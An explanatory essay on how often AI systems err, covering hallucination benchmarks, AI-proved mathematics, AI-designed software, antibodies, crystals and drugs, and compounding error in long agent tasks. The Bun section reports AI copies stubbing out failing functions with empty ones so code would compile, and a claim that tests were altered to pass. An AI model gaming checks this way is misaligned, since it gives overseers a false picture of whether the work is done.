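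The result counts against the idea that people are already nearly as persuasive as possible, but it doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction. Many donors are glad they gave to charity even though it cost them money, so persuading them to donate is different from persuading them to hand their savings to a fraudster. Tripling the persuasion rate is also weak evidence of control over any one person. If a canvasser persuaded 5% of the people she spoke to, an AI three times as effective would persuade 15% and fail with the other 85%.

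## How often are current systems wrong when they answer?

On a test of hard factual questions in late 2026, one leading AI system answered about 5% of the questions wrongly and another about 22%, although the second also gave more correct answers. Chaos and missing data don't explain these errors, because every question had an answer on record. The oracle model fits mathematics best, since a computer can check a finished proof. The newest systems seldom produce a false result that passes such a check, but they still fail on most of the hardest open problems.

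### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

An AI can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or say that it doesn't know. Accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right, treats the last two outcomes as equally bad. The table uses two invented systems, given the same 100 questions, to show how accuracy can hide a difference in how often they answer wrongly.

| System | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
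|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 60 | 38 | 2 | 60% | 95% | 22 |
| Decliner | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55% | 11% | 50 |

Guesser has the higher overall accuracy, but only 61% of the answers it gives are right (60 out of 98), compared with 92% for Decliner (55 out of 60). Someone who can't check the answers would do far better with Decliner.

The last two columns follow *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind a benchmark of the same name from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a declined question counts as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a system didn't get right, which also include those it declined or answered only partially.

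Guesser's 95% means that it gave a wrong answer to 95% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 95% of its answers were false. A system with 99 right answers and one wrong guess would have a hallucination rate of 100%, and a system that declined every question would have a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate of any model in early September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the leaders on accuracy.

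### Scores in late 2026

The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote them from academic and industry sources. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put the model's hallucination rate at 88%. The two figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro got about 54% of the questions right and 41% wrong.

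By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra held the record on the first version of *AA-Omniscience* with a score of 44. Artificial Analysis then removed the questions that had become too easy, so later scores aren't comparable. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The models rank differently on accuracy, where Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered only the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, together with its net score, implies that it got about 59% right and less than 5% wrong. The two models are real versions of Guesser and Decliner, respectively. About 76% of Fable's full answers were right, compared with about 93% of Carbon's.

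Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly, because its net score would then have been in the top three.

These figures overstate how often the models are wrong in everyday use. The questions are deliberately hard, and they test what a model can recall, whereas a system with web access could look up many of the facts. The models are unlikely to have done well by memorising the published questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

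Declining to answer is a crude form of calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. AA-Omniscience records only whether a system answered, so a model that declines the questions it would get wrong does well even if its stated percentages are useless. Forecasting tournaments score the percentages, but for future events rather than known facts.

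How often a model declines to answer also depends on its instructions. SimpleQA Verified, which Google built on earlier work by OpenAI, has 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science and sport. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test", and the average share of questions that models declined fell from 15% to less than 1%. The new scores make it easier to compare what models know, but they don't show whether a model would admit that it doesn't know.

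Google's own score for the benchmark combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. It still rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. For example, a model with a score of 60% can raise it by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 30%.

### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to errors that arise when a model first learns from text and to tests that then reward the model for guessing.

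The statistics behind the first cause also apply to birdwatching. Suppose a woman sees 100 birds in a forest, and 20 of them belong to species that she sees only once. The forest probably contains other species she hasn't seen, and the chance that her next bird belongs to one of them is about 20%. I. J. Good, who predicted the ultraintelligent machine, published this estimate in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

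The same reasoning works for birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in similar new text will be ones the model has never seen. A language model learns to write text like its training text, so it will also state birthdays for obscure people. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model can only guess, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such a model will get at least about 20% of the birthdays it states wrong, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

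Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They use "calibrated" in a special sense, to mean that the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text match how often such text occurs.

The 2025 paper extends the argument to other kinds of error by comparing writing statements with judging whether they are true. A model that wrote only true statements could also distinguish true statements from false ones, because it would give the false ones a very low probability. Where a model can't distinguish them, it must therefore sometimes write false ones. Its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its rate of misjudgements on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements.

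The second cause is easier to fix in principle. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A student with a 10% chance of guessing right expects a tenth of a point from a guess and nothing from a blank, so she should always guess. Because developers want models that do well on such tests, they end up with models that guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs one point, as in AA-Omniscience, a guess pays only when its chance of being right is above 50%. To make a guess pay only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be

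t/(1 − t)

points, which is 9 points for a confidence of 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used tests to adopt such penalties and to state the required confidence in the instructions.

With a penalty of 9 points, Gemini 4 Carbon's score would fall from 54 to about 18, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46 to about −130. Both models might decline to answer more often if the instructions mentioned the penalty.

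### Do language models have to hallucinate?

The proof in the 2023 paper covers only models that imitate the text they learned from, although the paper's title makes hallucination sound inevitable. The result need not hold for a system that looks facts up or says "I don't know".

The proof also assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has never seen the sum 3,417 + 2,586 can still work it out from the rules. A later theoretical paper, *Innovation* (2026), examines how much the result depends on such assumptions. One version of the bound proves nothing once the training text is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements. A further assumption removes this problem, and the paper adds its own lower bounds. The theory explains well why errors cluster among rare facts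 that follow no pattern, but nobody can use it to calculate a particular product's error rate.

Kalai and colleagues argued against simply adding more tests of hallucination, because developers focus most on the leaderboards that already dominate. Artificial Analysis did add a test, AA-Omniscience, but its *Comparison of Models* lists that test among the nine evaluations in the company's overall index, so a model that guesses badly also scores lower on that index. The company has also tightened a benchmark of legal work, so that a document containing a material hallucination now gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

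In about a year, the hallucination rate of Google's leading models fell from 88% to 11% (Carbon) and 4% (Argon). The test questions also changed during that time, and nobody outside Google can tell how much of the fall is due to the new questions. But a fall of that size is strong evidence that a high rate is not a fixed property of language models.

Customers may not want a system that avoids guessing by declining most of their questions, and its developer could lose them to a rival whose model always sounds sure. Declining also adds no knowledge. If Carbon replaced all its remaining errors with "I don't know", it would meet the oracle model's first assumption, that there are no errors. But it would still leave about 40% of the questions without a full answer, so it would fail the second assumption, that no question is out of range.

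### Errors in the answer key

The people and programs that write tests make mistakes too. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

If a tenth of the official answers on a test are wrong, a perfect oracle scores 90%, and a system that scores 95% must have matched some of the wrong answers. A test like AA-Omniscience would penalize an oracle more heavily for such errors. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, the oracle would have a net score of 94 and, because it never declines to answer, a hallucination rate of 100%. When two systems both score near the top of a test, the difference between their scores may come from faulty questions.

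### From 97.6% to 3%

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the corrected FrontierMath. But it solved 2 of 68 problems (3%) on another Epoch benchmark, which also came out in September 2026.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the online catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them from the 652 still open in August, looking for the most interesting and difficult. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

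Part of the gap between 97.6% and 3% comes from the choice of problems. Every Tier 4 problem has a known answer to check an AI's answer against, whereas no one had solved any of the 68. Lean also adds a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem earlier, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the 18-page proof could cite.

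Every failed attempt in the benchmark run ended because the AI ran out of budget without producing a proof that passed the check. When Lean, the proof checker, rejects a false proof, the result is no answer rather than a wrong one. Epoch assumes that Lean has bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through extremely rarely. An AI combined with a proof checker therefore makes almost no errors, although it still handles only a small range of problems.

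A checker also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Epoch ran further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and Astra solved five of the problems at least once. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem, but in only one of three attempts at two others. If each attempt has an independent one-in-three chance of success, ten attempts give a 98% chance of at least one correct answer, and the checker can identify it. Without a checker, a mathematician would have ten long arguments and no easy way to tell which was right.

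Epoch made 172 attempts at the remaining problems, and Astra solved none of them. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in total when all the failed attempts are included.

The number of solved problems has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone. Many came from one release by OpenAI.

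### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. These numbers don't give an error rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

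Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI released a set of manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the true share with errors is probably higher, since careful review of the rest will take much longer.

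Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* states that OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. The International Business Times account is more believable because Engadget also says that mathematicians still need to assess the results. The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts usually need months or years to review results of this importance.

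OpenAI also said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate them. His doubt is about how the AI reached its results, so the proofs could be correct even if he is right.

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about ten results by Astra that OpenAI announced in August. For its benchmark, Epoch deals with the first issue by fixing the formal statements in advance. It took 50 of them from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains and used AI to write the others, which Bloom then reviewed.

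Lean also can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. The people who announced the result made the mistake. "Open" on Bloom's website meant that he personally didn't know of a solution.

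Even so, the models have made real progress since then. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

### A correct proof that taught very little

OpenAI made its most famous mathematical claim on 8 September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as air and water, and the problem is whether their solutions always stay well behaved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for it, as it does for each of six other problems. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

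NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the AI's 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Mathematicians had hoped that a solution would give them new tools for understanding fluids, and that these would lead to better models of turbulence. An oracle that answered only "yes" or "no" would have helped even less with this.

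Some of the October manuscripts are just as hard to read. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarizes an article from The Conversation, whose author describes a senior colleague's attempt to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. The colleague found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a journal reviewer. The author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the major results, and the response described the result as a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence against the result, because it is another unchecked AI answer.

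### What a check is worth

An answer that nobody can check is worth less than one known to be correct. Suppose a lawyer saves $1,000 of work whenever an AI finds her a real precedent, but loses $9,000 whenever she cites one that doesn't exist. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she cites whatever it finds without checking, her gains and losses cancel out on average, so the AI is worth nothing to her.

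If she can look up each precedent for $100, she avoids the losses and gains an average of $800 per question. A well-calibrated AI would be worth more, because she could skip the check whenever the AI was almost certain. But if checking costs $900, perhaps because she has to redo most of the research, the AI is again worth nothing to her, even though 90% of its answers are correct.

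## Do designs made by AI work when they are built?

AI designs fail often in every field, but a failure matters less where people can test designs quickly. In one of the best published results for antibodies, about one design in six worked. That rate is excellent because a laboratory can test twenty designs at once in two weeks. Of the first ten AI-discovered drugs to finish phase 2 clinical trials, four succeeded, which is a higher rate, but each failure used up years of work and many millions of dollars.

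### Half a million lines in 11 days

Software is the easiest to test, because a computer can build and run a program in minutes. The largest well-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. Forgetting to do so makes the program use more and more memory, and doing it twice can crash it. Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

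In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had AI translate all 535,496 lines of Bun into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once. Whenever one copy wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in a good result.

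Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million checks. They don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they worked on the new version too. At first nothing ran, and at one stage the compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors. Some copies of Claude got rid of these by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. Sumner changed the instructions to forbid this, but the tests would also have exposed it. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all the operating systems that Bun supports, and Sumner accepted the new code.

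By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the old version didn't have. In one, the AI had put in a small temporary number with a note to replace it later, and nobody did. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects have more than that, but none of the tests did. Another fault came from a line of code that was missing from the finished product but not from the version programmers use to look for faults, so everything seemed fine until customers ran it.

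Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust these tests to catch the mistakes in a million new lines when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley may be biased, since Bun had just dropped his language, but the question is fair. Part of the answer is that a translation is easier to test than a new design, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Rust also rules out some of the old bugs automatically. But Kelley is right about anything that no test covers, such as the missing file names. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a further complaint, that the developers altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that they skipped or deleted none, but that doesn't rule out altering some.

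People outside the company have confirmed some of the benefits. Prisma, a software firm that runs a service on Bun, repeated a task that had made the old version use ever more memory. The old version exceeded the test's memory limit after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed at roughly an eighth of the limit for all 4,096. Sumner claims that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has run on the new version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison inspected his own copy in July and found convincing signs that it contained the new Bun (Willison, 2026). Even Kelley, who had doubted that the technology was good enough for such a translation, concedes that Sumner did it.

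The stable release took much longer than the translation. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists several missed release dates, starting with 7 July. The release came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the tests had all passed. It also included many new features and more than 2,900 fixed issues, according to the announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), so the translation was not the only reason for the delay. Another 202 fixes followed two weeks later. According to Sumner's release notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), at least five of them repaired things that had worked before version 1.4.0, though the notes don't list the translation as the cause.

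Even so, the whole process took less than four months instead of a year or more, and customers now use the result. The AI made thousands of mistakes, but most did no harm because a compiler or a test caught them within hours, at almost no cost.

### Proteins that stick to a target

Testing a protein takes only days or weeks longer than testing a program. Many medicines are antibodies, proteins that bind to one particular molecule, such as one on the surface of a cancer cell. To test a new antibody design, a laboratory orders the DNA for it, has cells make the protein, and measures whether it binds to the target.

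Until recently, designers needed many attempts. Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion*, screened thousands of designs per target to find a few that bound. In the same year, the company Chai Discovery reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* that it had tested at most 20 designs from its Chai-2 system for each of 52 targets, and that about 16% bound. Going from design to laboratory result took less than two weeks.

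If every design independently had the average 16% chance of binding, 20 attempts per target would produce at least one success for 97% of the targets, but Chai-2 succeeded for only half. Its failures must therefore cluster on certain targets, where designs repeatedly fail for the same reason. Ordering another 20 designs for one of these targets may not help much.

Results from other systems were also uneven. BindCraft makes simpler binding proteins, and its success rate ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the target (Pacesa and colleagues, 2025, *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*). In a harder test, Stark and colleagues (2025) tried their system, *BoltzGen*, on nine targets unlike any that biologists had already seen bound to another protein. It produced strong binders for six of them.

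All these figures come from the teams that built the systems, but they are still fairly convincing because binding is easy to measure and other laboratories can repeat the test. However, the two-week test measures only binding. To work as a medicine, an antibody also has to survive in the blood, avoid provoking the patient's immune system and change the course of a disease.

### An enzyme system with no known function

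On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had made a discovery in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. The gene-editing system CRISPR has a similar pattern.

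Amodei wrote that his company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism, and the shares of some gene-editing firms fell. But nobody knows yet what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Biologists should be able to turn the pattern into a tool faster than they did with CRISPR, since they now know what to look for, but they still have most of the work to do.

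Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic might have trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Anthropic considers the repeating pattern beside the enzyme Claude's main contribution, but Mestre says his group had also found that pattern, more than a year earlier.

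NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Outsiders can't check, because only Anthropic can inspect its training data, and it has not published the exact prompts. If the two findings are independent, they support each other, and the AI found in a day what specialists had thought worth four years of study. If Mestre's results reached the model, the 21 hours show only how fast it could rediscover them. The case is therefore not yet a sound basis for estimating how much AI speeds up discovery. Either way, the AI found a candidate for a tool and did not design it.

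### Novices in a laboratory

Someone also has to carry out the experiments, and good instructions may not be enough. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked on a series of biology tasks without a teacher for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time.

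AI did not significantly change how many people finished the core set of tasks, which was the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The same models had outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

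The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out a real effect. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. When the researchers pooled all the results afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it may have had no effect. The trial is good evidence that scores on written tests overstate how much an AI helps in the lab. It is much weaker evidence about what the models of late 2026 can do, because the models tested are now more than a year old, and experienced biologists or robots might make better use of them.

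### Crystals on paper and in the oven

New materials could improve batteries, solar cells and computer chips. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) presented GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes new crystals. GNoME predicted 2.2 million structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to be promising candidates. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures. This is a useful check on the predictions, but those laboratories had not worked from GNoME's list.

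"Stable" here means that, according to a calculation, the crystal shouldn't turn into some combination of other known materials at absolute zero. The calculation doesn't show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri went through the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical product.

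The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, then seemed to turn predicted materials into real ones. It mixed and heated powders, examined the results with X-rays and chose its next recipe without human help. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 target materials that nobody had made before.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The main problem was disorder, where atoms of different elements mix at random over the same positions in a crystal. A computer might predict a new crystal in which atoms of two metals alternate in neat rows, but the metals often mix in the oven, and the product is then a material that chemists have known for decades. The ordered and disordered versions can have very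 similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software mistook the known material for the new one. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the study as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory can do.

The A-Lab's test was fast and cheap, but it was a poor measure of what mattered. A laboratory that learns from such a test gets better at producing results that pass but are wrong. Bun's programmers had a similar problem on a smaller scale when Claude emptied the faulty functions so that the code would compile, but they also had a second, stricter test.

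Newer systems are meant to design materials with a particular property, not just stable ones. Microsoft's MatterGen, which Zeni and colleagues (2025) describe in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, designed a compound to have a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made it and measured 169, a respectable result for a first attempt. But the metals in the sample were again disordered, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

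Okabe and colleagues (2025) used another system, SCIGEN, to look for crystals with unusual magnetic behaviour. It generated ten million candidates, and a million of them passed a check for stability. The team simulated 26,000 in detail and made two. Both had properties broadly in line with the predictions. At that rate, the field has far more ideas than it can test. A better AI could make a better choice of which two crystals to make, but trying all 26,000 would take many more ovens or much more reliable robots.

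### The paper that MIT disowned

For a few months, economists believed they had good data on how AI affects a real materials laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described an unnamed American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. The paper spread widely before a journal had accepted it. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize in economics, and his MIT colleague David Autor praised it, and other economists cited it as rare direct evidence that AI speeds up innovation.

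In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew the materials industry took his doubts about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor, who alerted MIT. In May the university said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave few details, citing student privacy. The two professors also disowned the findings.

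Any forecast that relied on the paper's 44% figure needs a new source for it, but the paper's collapse doesn't show that AI is useless in materials research. The numbers were believable partly because they fell between hype and disappointment. No reader could check them without access to the company, whereas the A-Lab's critics could at least look at the X-ray data.

### Drugs in patients

Medicines have the slowest and most expensive tests. In phase 1 of a clinical trial, researchers give a drug to a small group of people to check whether it is safe and what dose they tolerate. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works, usually in dozens or hundreds of patients. In phase 3, they have to confirm the benefit in a larger group, often over several years.

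Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs in phase 1, 21 succeeded (88%), compared with a historical range of about 40% to 65%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is roughly the usual rate. With so few drugs, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

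If the difference between the phases is real, it makes sense. Passing phase 1 depends largely on the molecule's properties, such as whether it damages the liver, and chemists have plenty of data from which an AI can learn to predict these. Phase 2 also tests the idea behind the drug, that blocking a certain protein will help people with a certain disease. Even a perfectly designed molecule fails if that idea is wrong, and the data needed to test it often don't exist until somebody runs the trial.

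The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to block and to design the molecule. Getting from the choice of protein to a drug candidate took about 18 months, which is fast. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reported a phase 2a trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, the patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

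That is encouraging, but each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients. The difference of about 119 millilitres could be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 130 by a rough calculation from the published ranges. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and larger trials are needed to tell whether the benefit is real.

Recursion, a company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, identified REC-994 as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. In 2024 a trial with 62 patients found the drug safe, and brain scans showed signs of a possible benefit. Longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025.

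Whether any AI-designed drug has succeeded in phase 3 depends on what counts as AI. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials. Its inventors found the molecule with software from Schrödinger, which mainly simulates the physics of how a molecule fits a protein. In 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID vaccine built from proteins that scientists at the University of Washington designed by computer, using older methods than today's AI. Both cases show that a drug designed largely on a computer can pass phase 3, the hardest stage of testing.

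Both could also be tested unusually quickly. Psoriasis is visible on the skin, so a doctor can judge after 16 weeks whether it has cleared. The vaccine's trial measured antibodies in the blood and compared them with those from an existing vaccine, so nobody had to wait for people to fall ill. There is no such quick test yet for a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, and its trial could take many years even if the design were perfect.

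### The price of a failed design

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Field | Designs put to the test | Result | Time for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (Bun) | 1 translation of 535,496 lines | Passed every existing test; 19 known new faults by July | 11 days, including the writing; 14 more weeks to a stable release |
| Antibodies (Chai-2) | Up to 20 for each of 52 targets | About 16% bound, with successes for half of the targets | Under 2 weeks |
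| Crystals (A-Lab) | 58 | 41 claimed; none of them new, according to critics | 17 days |
| AI-discovered drugs in phase 2 | 10 | 4 succeeded | Usually years |

A field's success rate doesn't show how useful AI is there, because usefulness also depends on how much each test costs and how long it takes. Suppose one design in ten works. If a test costs $100 and takes two weeks, a laboratory can test a hundred designs at once and find about ten that work within the month, for $10,000. An AI whose designs worked twice as often would save it $5,000 for the same number of successes. If the test is a trial that costs $50 million and takes three years, a company spends an average of $500 million per success. The better AI would save it $250 million per success, but each trial would still take three years.

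Better designs are therefore worth the most money where tests are expensive, but they save the least time there. A faster or more accurate test can help more. If researchers found a blood test that reliably showed within three months whether an Alzheimer's drug was working, even a mediocre designer could learn from dozens of attempts in the time one takes today. AI might well help find such a test, which could be more valuable than any single drug it designs.

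Even a perfect designer would have to wait for trials, at least at first, because nobody would know it was perfect. Before letting a new drug skip its trials, a regulator would want a long record of designs that worked. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the designs fail, the regulator would need to see about 300 succeed in a row. The United States approves around 50 new drugs a year, so even if the AI designed all of them, building that record would take about six years.

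## What do small error rates do to long tasks?

An AI that gets 99% of its steps right has only a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99^100). Over 1,000 steps, its chance is about 1 in 23,000. These figures assume that one mistake ruins the task and that nobody catches it. If somebody can easily catch mistakes, the same AI can finish far longer tasks.

Small improvements in accuracy are also valuable. An AI with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of getting through 693. The improvement adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it do tasks ten times as long.

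### A half-life for AI agents

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that they complete at a stated success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how success falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

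P(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. For the same reason, an AI that gets a day's work right half the time will get two days' work right only a quarter of the time.

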